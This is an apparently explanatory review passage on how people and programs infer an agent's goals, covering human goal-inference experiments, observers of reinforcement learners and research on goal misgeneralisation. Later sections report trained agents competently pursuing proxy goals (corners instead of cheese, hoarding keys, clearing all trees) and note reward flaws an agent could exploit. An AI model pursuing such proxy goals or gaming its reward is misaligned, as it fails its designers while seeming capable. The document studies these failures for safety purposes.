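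The researchers tested mistaken goals only in a second task, with lettered blocks, because a gem has no equivalent of a misspelling. Thirty-two people each watched ten animations in which an agent stacked blocks to spell one of five words. In one, it stacked "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People identified "pear" once all four letters were in the tower, even though the order was wrong. The $\beta$ model gave "reap" a higher probability than "pear", because the agent could turn "paer" into "reap" in four moves, while correcting it to "pear" would take six.

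The simpler model did surprisingly well on planning mistakes in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this was because the agent could undo these mistakes in one or two actions, which made them look much like random slips. The advantage of modelling limited planning may therefore depend on how long the agent follows a bad plan before turning back.

Participants earned points in proportion to the probability they gave the true goal. They averaged 28 points in the maze and 37 with the blocks, but converting these scores into a percentage of correct answers would require the number of points available. The researchers excluded two people from the first analysis and five from the second for failing comprehension questions or scoring too few points. Excluding low scorers is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it can also remove people who tried and found the task hard.

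The scoring may have affected how people answered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the goal is the red gem and a 0.4 probability that it is the blue one. Selecting only red earns 0.6 of a point on average, while selecting both earns 0.5 whichever is right. The scoring rewarded people for naming a single gem even when they were unsure.

### Instructions as well as actions

A later study, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), assessed participants with the Brier score, which gives more credit for admitting uncertainty. The score penalises the squared difference between each stated probability and the actual outcome. The same person would receive an average penalty of 0.8 for selecting red alone and 0.5 for selecting both gems.

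The study used a version of the gem maze with two characters, presented as a human and a robot assistant, who worked together to get one of four gems for the human. At the start, the human might say something like "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Sixty participants saw the instructions and another 60 saw only the movements. Both groups judged the team's goal at four or five points along each path.

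If a human asks a robot to open the blue door, the request is evidence about which gem is the goal before either has moved. Ying and colleagues' model computes the best joint plan for each gem, picks out the important actions the robot would have to take, and uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely the human's words would be under that plan. It then combines this estimate with the probability of the moves. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.96 with people's. The study also found that instructions made inferences faster and less uncertain, and that later moves resolved any remaining ambiguity.

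The model assumes that the human's words describe the team's actual plan. That fits a cooperative team, but an observer who relied on it would do badly if the speaker were joking or lying.

### Passages that some people overlook

An agent can also end up at the wrong square because its model of the map is wrong. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people take this into account and reported how many participants answered correctly.

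Their grids contain a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blue blocks. Most squares in a block are dark blue and impassable, but some are light blue *notches* that a walker can go through. The researchers compare the blocks to city buildings, some of which are unlocked. A walker who overlooks the notches treats every block as solid and goes around it. In some grids, such a walker cannot reach the pink goal.

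The walkers were simulated, so the researchers knew which colour each one preferred and whether it was aware of the notches. There were four walkers, one for each combination of these traits, and the researchers presented them to participants as people with names such as Janet and David. Each of the 100 participants watched every walker cross three grids and answered two true-or-false questions about each one: whether this person realised they could walk through notches, and whether they preferred the pink goal to the yellow one.

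A walker who prefers pink but overlooks the notches is the hard case. It reaches pink in the first grid, where no notch is needed, but goes to yellow in the other two because pink seems unreachable. A program that infers only rewards, and assumes the walker knows the whole map, infers that the walker prefers yellow. The researchers compared this program with one that jointly infers the walker's preference and awareness of the notches.

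A simplified calculation shows how much this changes the answer. Suppose either colour is equally likely to be the favourite, and a walker who thinks both are reachable goes to the favourite 95% of the time. If the walker knows about the notches, the three choices have a probability of

$$0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.002$$

for someone who prefers pink, and

$$0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.045$$

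for someone who prefers yellow. The observer therefore gives pink a probability of only about 0.05. Now suppose the observer thinks the walker is as likely to overlook the notches as to notice them. A walker who overlooks them has to go to yellow in the last two grids whatever their preference, so only the first choice is informative. The probability that the walker prefers pink rises to about 0.91.

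The proportions of participants who correctly identified the preferred colour were:

| Preferred colour | Walker aware of notches | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.99 |
| Pink | No | 0.70 |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.98 |
| Yellow | No | 0.98 |

Seventy of the 100 participants answered correctly, which is very unlikely to be luck even with only two possible answers. The true proportion is probably between about 60% and 79%. The joint program also got this case right, while the reward-only program gave the wrong answer with high confidence. Some of the 30 participants who answered incorrectly may have counted how often the walker reached each colour, which gives the wrong answer here but should work for the other three walkers.

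Rane and colleagues also report that people's judgements about preferences had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint program and 0.757 with the reward-only program. Each correlation is based on four data points, one per walker. By a standard approximation, the 95% range is about 0.13 to 0.999 for the joint program and −0.75 to 0.99 for the reward-only program, so the correlations are weak evidence about which program matches people better. The hard case is better evidence, because the programs gave opposite answers there and most people's answers matched the joint program's.

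The instructions probably made the hard case easier. Before the test, the researchers told participants that a walker might overlook notches, because they can be hard to see or the walker isn't paying attention, and that a goal may then seem out of reach. They also said that each walker always picks their preferred colour if it seems reachable. Participants could then work out the answer from the first grid alone, because both colours were reachable there without notches and the walker chose pink. Outside the experiment, observers would first have to realise without a hint that the walker might have misread the map, and fewer than 70% might do so.

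## What do people infer when the agent is a reinforcement learner?

People who watch a reinforcement learner can tell that it is improving, but they find it hard to predict what it will do. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) scored such predictions and found that accuracy was low, though above chance. Part of the difficulty is that a learner makes some moves only to explore, bases others on poor estimates, and changes its policy as it learns.

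### Why a learner is harder to read than a planner

Q-learning agents usually explore by choosing a random action on a fixed proportion of their moves. If that proportion is 10% and there are four actions, the agent takes an action other than the one it currently estimates to be best on 7.5% of its moves, because a random choice picks one of the other three actions three times out of four. About 37% of six-move walks then contain at least one such move. The $\beta$ formula fits these moves poorly because it gives worse actions lower probabilities, while an exploring agent is as likely to take the worst action as the second best.

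The agent's other moves follow estimates that may be wrong. In the example grid, pink is worth 10, yellow is worth 3, steps carry no penalty and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent happens to reach yellow first, its estimate for stepping into yellow becomes positive, and on later visits so do its estimates for the moves leading there. Every estimate on the way to pink is still zero, so the agent walks to yellow except when it explores. An observer who says the agent is heading for yellow will predict its moves well, but would be wrong to conclude that yellow is worth more than pink.

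A step penalty can mislead people in a different way. If every entry starts at zero and each move loses the agent 1 point, an ordinary move gets a negative entry the first time the agent tries it, while untried moves stay at zero. The agent therefore favours moves it has not yet tried. It has no destination, but someone who sees it go up in one episode and left in the next may think it has changed its mind about where to go.

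The formula for a path's likelihood also assumes that the agent follows a single policy throughout. Suppose an agent wanders for ten episodes, ending five at the pink corner and five at the yellow, and then goes to pink in the next ten. An observer who pools all twenty episodes counts 15 for pink and 5 for yellow. If the observer treats each episode as a noisy choice between equally distant corners, with $\beta$ at 1, they would infer that pink is worth only $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ points more than yellow. The last ten episodes alone suggest a much larger difference.

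### Predicting a Q-learning agent on new grids

Nguyen and Gonzalez used 11-by-11 grids with up to six single-cell obstacles and four objects, coloured blue, green, orange and purple. An episode ended when the agent took any object or reached 31 steps. For each agent, one object carried almost all the reward. The agent lost 0.01 per move and 0.05 for walking into a wall.

The agents learned by Q-learning for 500 episodes in each grid, so they carried their reward function over to a new grid rather than a policy learned in an earlier one.

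The researchers varied difficulty by changing how much further away the best object was than the nearest other object, the *distractor*. The best object was at most one step further away in "simple" grids and at least four steps further in "complex" grids. They did not control the difference in "random" grids.

The study had 198 online participants after exclusions for failed attention checks. Each watched an agent move through 20 random grids. The animation paused halfway along the path so the participant could guess the agent's next move and which object it was after, then showed the rest of the path. Participants were then tested on two new grids of each difficulty. They saw only the starting layout and had to predict the agent's first move and the object it would take.

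Nguyen and Gonzalez compared these predictions with those of a memory model. It draws on *instance-based learning theory*, according to which people decide by recalling similar past cases. The model stores each case as a situation, an action and an outcome. How readily it retrieves a case depends on the case's activation:

$$A = \ln \sum_{t'} (t - t')^{-d} + \text{noise}$$

Here $t$ is the present time and each $t'$ is a time when the case occurred. With the standard decay of $d = 0.5$, an occurrence four steps ago adds 0.5 to the sum and one a hundred steps ago adds 0.1, so recent and frequent cases count most. The model then averages the stored outcomes, weighting each by its probability of retrieval. The researchers used standard parameter values and did not fit the model to people's answers.

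In a simulation with 100 agents at each difficulty, the model made the following proportions of correct predictions, shown with 95% margins:

| Grid | First move | Object taken |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Random | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Complex | 0.34 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |

Guessing would score 0.25, so the model did only slightly better than chance in complex grids. With only one move from each earlier grid, its accuracy fell further and varied little with difficulty.

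Like the model, people were more accurate in simple grids than in complex ones on both questions. Their average accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's at any difficulty. This does not show that the two match, because the margins on the model's scores are 8 or 9 percentage points, and people and the model could have the same average while giving different answers to individual grids. The model was trained on 500 episodes but received information about the grid only through the agent's moves, while people saw 20 training episodes with the whole grid in view.

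People could score low here even if they had identified the agent's goal, because the researchers scored predictions against what the agent did, and in complex grids the agents often ended up with a nearby distractor. If an agent took its best object 60% of the time, an observer who knew which object was best and always named it would score only 0.60. The score combines two skills, identifying the goal and predicting the agent's failures. Asking people separately which object gives the agent the most reward and which object it will take would measure these skills separately.

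Participants also answered questions about false beliefs, perspective-taking and what one person thinks another person thinks. Their scores did not correlate significantly with their accuracy on the grids. Each test had only four questions, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

A second experiment, without human participants, tested the memory model on agents that might hold false beliefs. An agent that preferred the blue object had to reach a star first, and the objects could change places in the meantime. If the agent did not see the change, it should go back to where the blue object had been. Agents that moved at random often failed to go back, and the model treated this as evidence that they had seen the change.

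### What observers say about a learning agent

Hilpert and colleagues used the think-aloud interviews mentioned earlier to study how observers make sense of the agent's learning, whereas multiple-choice questions measure only whether an observer picks the right object. The grid was FrozenLake, where a small elf has to cross ice without falling into holes. Five of the nine participants were students with some exposure to reinforcement learning.

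Of the 264 statements from the interviews, 127 fell under four themes. Fifty were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. The remaining statements included some about the agent's perception or feelings and some about the environment. The questions may have encouraged people to describe the agent in human terms, since one was about what was going on in its "brain".

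For a larger study with 34 online participants, the researchers replaced the elf with a cone-shaped robot. In the navigation task, a Q-learning agent cleaned two patches of dirt in an 8-by-8 room, avoided vases and left through an exit. In the manipulation task, a robot arm pushed a box of medication across a table to a target. The arm learned with a method that uses neural networks to choose continuous movements, so the study covered more than tabular learning on a grid.

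Participants watched three videos of each task, from early, middle and late in training. After each one they estimated how much of the task the agent had learned, rated how relevant each theme was, and answered an open question about each. With 34 people, six videos and four themes, that makes 816 responses, from which the researchers coded 1,105 statements. The main categories were:

| Theme | Categories and number of statements |
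|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving the task (276), doing it well (55), learning about the environment (13), no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | The environment (89), the task and its outcomes (86), how to act (78), lack of knowledge (43) |
| Decision making | Based on expected outcomes (90), based on experience (65), undirected (49), no decisions (28) |
| Learning | From feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27), no learning (12) |

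The questionnaire asked about each theme by name, so only the interviews provide evidence of whether people raise these themes unprompted. The researchers also note that the coding was subjective and that future replications should measure agreement between coders.

The numbers for goals need particular care because Hilpert and colleagues told participants before each task what the robot was supposed to do and how the environment rewarded it. Most answers about goals nearly repeated this briefing, such as that the robot wanted to "find the dirt and clean it". Participants were also asked "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?", which presupposes that it has some. The study therefore records which goals people attribute to a learner when they already know its task. Testing whether they could discover an unknown goal would require agents with different rewards and participants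 who did not know which agent had which reward.

Even with this briefing, people added goals that the reward function lacked. One participant thought the arm was trying to "safely place it across the table for the patient", but the arm's reward depended on the distance to the target and on delivery, with no term for safety. Interviewees had given the same kind of answer about reaching the exit safely. On FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the episode, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit still learns to avoid holes. "It avoids danger" can therefore describe the agent's behavior well even when its reward function has no term for danger.

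Other additions are partly right for the same reason. Participants said that the cleaning robot wanted to work efficiently or quickly, and a trained agent may well behave that way because discounting favours short routes. The goal of mapping the room is harder to defend, because a basic Q-learning agent explores by choosing random actions and has no separate goal of learning the layout. The story around the task probably also contributed, since a participant who said that the arm's goal was to help the elderly is very unlikely to have inferred that from the motion of a box.

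Participants' estimates of the agents' progress rose over training in both tasks and closely followed the actual progress curves, which the researchers based on cumulative reward. Early on, participants rated the cleaning robot as learning faster, and later they gave the arm the higher ratings. They also rated all four themes as more relevant in later videos, so goals and knowledge seemed more useful for explaining the behaviour as it became more competent.

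However, participants knew what counted as success and could see dirt disappear or the box arrive. Every agent they watched also eventually mastered its task. The result shows that people can follow progress towards a known goal, but not whether they would notice an agent getting steadily better at something its designers did not intend.

### Misreadings and a signal meant to correct them

People's estimates of progress can be accurate on average even when their explanations are mistaken. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined the 816 responses, along with 204 descriptions of how participants would have taught the robot, for ways people misjudged the learning.

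Some participants thought an exploring agent was aimless or failing to learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". Exploratory moves in Q-learning are often random, so they can be aimless, but the agent still learns from them by updating its table after each one.

Other participants expected steadier improvement than reinforcement learning produces. One thought the robot's knowledge "vanishes" when it made an error on its third attempt, and another dismissed a success as an accident. The videos may have made progress look more erratic than it was. The navigation agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers saved its policy every 500. If each walk in a video came from a different saved policy, the video showed about seven walks out of more than 3,000 episodes.

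Participants also thought the robot had its priorities wrong. One described avoiding furniture as "clearly a primary goal" and said the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way. A planner that avoided furniture at the expense of reaching the exit would seem to care more about furniture, but a learner might do the same because it has already encountered the vases and has not yet learned to associate its early moves with the exit's reward.

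*Grounding Insight* calls these patterns frequent but does not count them. The earlier coding found only 12 statements that the agent was not learning and 4 that it had no goal, which suggests that outright denials were uncommon. The 49 descriptions of undirected decisions are harder to classify, because many may have been correct.

The researchers proposed a signal, called Insight, that would show when an agent is learning even if its behaviour looks unsuccessful. It uses the *temporal-difference error*, which is the quantity in square brackets in the Q-learning update shown earlier, except that the entry for the agent's actual next action replaces the highest entry. If $\delta_t$ is the error at move $t$, the signal is

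$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{|\delta_{t-1}| + |\delta_{t-2}| + \dots + |\delta_{t-N}|}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of recent moves in the average, set to five in their tests. They ignore the error's sign because a pleasant surprise and a disappointment can both teach the agent something.

In the earlier Q-learning example, the agent's first step into pink has an error of 9. On a second walk by the same route, the error for this final step falls to 4.5. The error for the step before it rises from −1 to 4, because that step leads to a cell whose value the agent has begun to learn. Over many walks, the large errors move back towards the start and then fade.

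Hilpert and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of the cleaning task. The signal peaked sharply within the first 2,400 steps, before the rate of reward visibly rose. It continued in shrinking waves after the robot's behaviour had settled, because the table was still changing. Vases kept producing strong signals late in training because the robot rarely hit them and so had few chances to correct its estimates.

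The researchers did not show the Insight signal to observers, so whether it would stop people from mistaking exploration for failure is untested. It also has limits as a measure of learning. Suppose a square gives either 10 points or nothing, with equal probability, and the agent has correctly learned to expect 5. Every visit still produces an error of 5, although the agent has nothing more to learn about the average. Insight also does not show what the agent is learning to seek, only the size of its corrections, so it would look much the same for an agent that was learning to exploit a flaw in its reward.

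### What a program can infer from the learning itself

Watching an agent learn can also provide evidence about its goals that watching a trained agent does not. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit. Her early laps take her into dangerous situations, and her reactions show which ones she wants to avoid. An expert may never enter those situations, which leaves an observer without evidence about those parts of the track.

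Their method infers rewards from changes in the policy. It assumes that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward, and searches for the reward function whose predicted adjustments are closest to the observed ones. Once the agent is optimal, its policy stops changing, so the method gets no more data.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses a choice between two actions to show how a learner's choices can reveal more about its preferences than a planner's. Each action gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. A planner that knows this has no reason to favour either action, so its choices don't show which fruit it prefers. If a learner that doesn't know the probabilities gets a banana from one action and then tends to repeat that action, it probably likes bananas.

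Giles and Chan's program uses such evidence by keeping an imaginary learner for every candidate reward function, each starting with a table of zeros. After an observed episode, the program calculates the reward each learner would have received on that path and updates that learner's table. The next episode is evidence for the reward functions whose learners were likely to produce it.

In one test, the candidates were four shaped reward functions that all lead a fully informed noisy agent to the same policy. As the earlier result on shaping implies, watching such an agent gave the program no information about which was correct. When the program watched a learner with $\beta$ at 5, it eventually became almost certain of the right one. A learner's early behavior helps distinguish the functions because it reacts to each reward as it arrives, while shaping cancels out for an agent that knows the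 full consequences of its moves.

Giles and Chan also used a 5-by-5 grid based on FrozenLake, with a hole and two reward squares worth 0 to 4 points each. That gives 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior of 4%. At $\beta = 2$, a Q-learning agent could reveal more about its rewards than a noisy agent that already knew the grid. At $\beta = 10$, the agent that already knew the grid revealed more, so watching a learner is not always more informative.

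Inferring the true reward function also depends on modelling how the agent learns. When the program assumed the agent had a fixed policy, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 episodes. The earliest episodes misled it most. Modelling the learning inaccurately did much less harm than ignoring it. In one set of tests, the program could get an important setting of the learning algorithm considerably wrong and still give the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

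In these simulations, the program had the possible learning rules and could repeat the agent's calculations, which a person watching a video cannot do. Some participants in the robot study explained behaviour by feedback and past mistakes. That is the right kind of explanation, but nobody has shown in these experiments that people can use it to infer an unknown reward.

How much even an ideal program can recover depends on the type of learner. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, first consider *no-regret* learners. In the simplest case, with a single state, the learner's regret after $T$ choices is

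$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t)$$

which is how much more it would have earned by taking the best action every time. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

A program watching such a learner can do nearly as well as the learner by guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one. But no program can guarantee an accurate estimate of all the rewards, however long it watches. If the learner settles on pink, an observer may be unable to tell from its choices whether yellow is worth 1 point less or 9 points less.

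An observer can infer more if the learner's estimates approach the truth and it keeps choosing by the $\beta$ formula, because it then still takes inferior actions at rates that depend on how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a program that knows $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards can estimate each reward from how often the learner takes each action, with an average error that shrinks over time.

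## Does behaviour in the training grid show which goal was learned?

Suppose an agent trains on thousands of 5-by-5 grids. The walls and the starting cell vary, but a pink square is always in the top-right corner. The agent gets 10 points for entering the pink square and loses 1 point per move. By the end of training, it takes a shortest path to the pink square every time. Its goal might be to reach the pink square or to reach the top-right corner, and both goals would lead to the same paths in every training grid.

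An observer who starts by giving each goal a probability of 0.50 will still be at 0.50 after a thousand training paths, because every move is equally likely under both goals. One new grid can separate the goals if, for example, pink is in the top-left corner, both top corners are stop states, and the agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, six moves from each of those corners. A step left is then evidence for "pink" and a step right is evidence for "top-right corner", just as such steps separated pink from yellow in the earlier calculation.

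The experimenter can't identify the learned goal from the reward function, because the rewards in training were as ambiguous as the agent's behaviour is to an observer. An agent heading for the corner earned exactly as many points as one heading for pink, so the rewards didn't favour either policy. Which one the agent ends up with depends on what the network learns most easily, and partly on chance.

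### Wrong goals, wrong rewards and incompetence

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. It is easy to confuse with two other failures:

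| Failure | Does the agent act competently? | Does it earn the reward used in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward function | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | No |
| Incompetence | No | No |

The boat race described earlier has a wrong reward function, so an agent that only steps back and forth earns a high reward. An agent that walks to an empty corner while pink is elsewhere earns a low reward, even though its reward function correctly expresses what the designers wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

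*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from incompetence using an agent in a three-dimensional world. The agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralisation: it skilfully followed the bot and lost points throughout. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it failed through incompetence and got stuck near the top of the map.

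Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to succeed. Their definition is based on which tasks the agent's behaviour can be seen as solving, and there may be several. It does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether a program could distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, based on its path through a 20-by-20 grid. The program compared two explanations. In one, the agent is heading for some square, with occasional random moves. In the other, it follows a fixed rule that picks an action from the type of cell in front of it. The program gave the goal-directed explanation a probability above 0.999 for paths to the correct goal and for paths to the place where the goal used to be.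 It gave that explanation a probability of 0.07 for an agent that wandered until it found a memorised route.

The researchers scripted all of these paths, so the test shows that the definition works on clear cases, but not that the program can diagnose a real network. They and Shah's team named the trained agents' mistaken goals themselves, without asking outside observers, so neither team's experiments show whether people would spot a misgeneralised goal without being told to look for one.

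### Mazes, keys and trees

Langosco and colleagues used a maze in which a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. They trained one agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The agent ignored it and went to the corner. When the cheese's position varied during training, agents still relied on location until the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

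A second maze experiment tested whether an agent had learned to pursue a colour or a shape, the ambiguity noted earlier for Minigrid's red balls. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Its paths in training could not have revealed this preference, because the yellow line always had both features. It's also debatable whether the choice was a mistake, because the training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape.

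In the keys-and-chests maze, the agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

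In Shah and colleagues' *tree gridworld*, the agent's own progress creates the new situation. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them remain. It learns continuously, and nobody resets the grid. At first it chops so few trees that about ten are usually standing, and any improvement in its chopping earns more reward. An observer could not tell then whether it was learning to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. Later it becomes good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and it earns almost nothing for a long period before it learns to leave small groups of trees alone.

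One could object that the agent never had the goal of fast chopping and just did not know that cleared trees grow back slowly. The same doubt arose with the walkers who overlook notches. Shah and colleagues answer that the agent could chop at different speeds, so it had the skill it needed and used it for the wrong task. This answer fits their behavioural definition but does not establish whether the agent's goal or its knowledge was at fault.

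An agent can learn the wrong goal even when training contains the information needed to distinguish it from the right one. In another of their grids, monsters chase an agent that earns reward for collecting apples but not for collecting shields, which protect it from the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so they concentrated on shields. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

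### How often training must separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how common experience that separates the two goals has to be. They call the unintended goal a *proxy* and each layout a *level*. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the true goal, and *non-distinguishing* otherwise. The grids with pink in the top-right corner are non-distinguishing, and the new grid with pink in the top-left corner is distinguishing. Moving pink does not always make a level distinguishing, because the agent may have to pass through pink's new position on its way to the corner.

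Their measure of failure is regret, here calculated for a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the average total reward under the true goal. In the new grid, the best policy earns 10 − 6 = 4 and a policy that walks to the wrong corner earns −6, so its regret is 10. In the training grids its regret is zero.

Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. If one training grid in a hundred were like the new one, the corner-seeking policy would lose only 0.1 points per grid on average. Training that stops within 0.1 points of the best possible average could therefore end with that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The proof shows that misgeneralisation is possible when levels that distinguish the goals are rare, but not that it is likely.

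*Minimax regret* training instead aims to minimise a policy's highest regret on any level. A policy that goes to the corner has a regret of 10 on at least one level, even if that level is rare, while one that goes to pink has no regret on any level. The researchers prove that a policy close enough to the minimax optimum must do nearly as well as possible on the true goal after deployment. The proof assumes that the levels include the situations the agent will meet and that the reward is correct in all of them.

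They tested this in three sets of procedurally generated mazes. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested agents only on distinguishing levels.

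*Domain randomisation*, the standard method, draws training levels from the fixed mixture. It taught agents the true goal only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mixture in the corner and keys mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. With smaller shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels.

The regret-based methods store the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and train on those more often. In the corner maze, all of them taught the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version also edits stored levels to make similar ones and computes the best possible score exactly. It taught the true goal in all three mazes even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

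That exact score is rarely available in practice. The more realistic versions estimated it from the highest score the agent had achieved on a level. In the keys maze, the method that edits levels did worse than domain randomisation when it relied on this estimate. The distinguishing levels in this maze have few chests, so the agent seldom reached a high score on them by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, so the method neglected the levels that mattered most.

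Observers also have trouble when grids that distinguish the goals are rare. If 1% of grids do so and someone watches 50 chosen at random, there is about a 61% chance that none of them will distinguish the goals. An observer can avoid this by building a grid that does, but only if they have thought of the proxy. Searching for grids with high regret doesn't require a list of proxies, but it does require knowing the true goal.

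One diagnostic grid may still not be enough to show which goal a trained agent has learned. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents found it in part of the maze but not elsewhere. An observer who tested only one position where an agent found the cheese would have concluded that the agent had learned the right goal.

### Predicting a goal from training history

If paths in the training grid cannot identify the goal, the training history might help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one such goal, and others had two in succession. Some mazes also contained a distractor object worth no points. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move.

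The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Most choices fitted a single ranking, although the agents could have behaved erratically because training had not taught them how to choose. Scores computed from three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

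Colour and shape predicted reward equally well in training, but shape usually had more influence on what agents preferred. Crosses had the most influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Preferences also depended on the combination of colour and shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. This makes it less surprising that Langosco and colleagues' agent chose colour over shape, and it means an observer can't rely on a rule such as "these agents learn shapes".

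Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. Those trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought blue objects and diamonds. When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned much less about the new shape. Two agents can therefore both competently reach red crosses in the last training maze but choose differently elsewhere.

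Brown and Young predict these choices with a method called *latent policy gradients*, which replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten changing numbers, $w$. An object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's colour and shape, and the matrix $S$ describes how strongly agents respond to each feature and which features they tend to confuse. Given objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

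$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

The 1 stands for the possibility that the agent reaches neither object before the time limit of 200 steps.

To predict an agent's preferences, the program simulates its training by adjusting $w$ step by step until the goal object's value reaches a fixed target. These adjustments also change the values of objects that resemble the goal. A second stage of training starts with the final $w$ from the first. If the new goal is already valuable because it is red, its value needs to rise only a little to reach the target, so its new shape gains little value. The second stage does not specifically remove the value of old features, so that value persists.

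With the published settings, the model predicts that an agent trained only on red crosses will assign a value of about 1.43 to a red cross, 0.57 to a blue cross and −1.34 to a red ring. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent should reach the blue cross first about 58% of the time, the red ring first 9% of the time, and neither 33% of the time.

The researchers measured how far the predicted frequencies were from the observed ones, with zero as a perfect score. They compared the full model with versions that ignored some of the training history:

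| Model | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions were clearly worse when the model used only the most recent goal instead of both. Including the order of the two goals helped much less, although order did matter when the goals shared a feature. The full model correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in 88% of pairs, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither. Both percentages come from the data used to fit the model, so they probably overstate its accuracy on new agents.

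The model has 57 settings shared by all the agents, and fitting them required the choices of many agents with known histories. An observer with one unfamiliar agent would not have this data. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per history, all with the same learning algorithm and type of network, so their results don't show how much agents with the same history differ.

### Evidence from inside the agent

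An observer who can inspect the agent's internals may find evidence that its paths do not provide. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco's maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

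Researchers first examined the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after accounting for the number of steps, as if the network responded to cheese that looked close. So neither seeking the cheese nor seeking the corner fully describes the network's behaviour.

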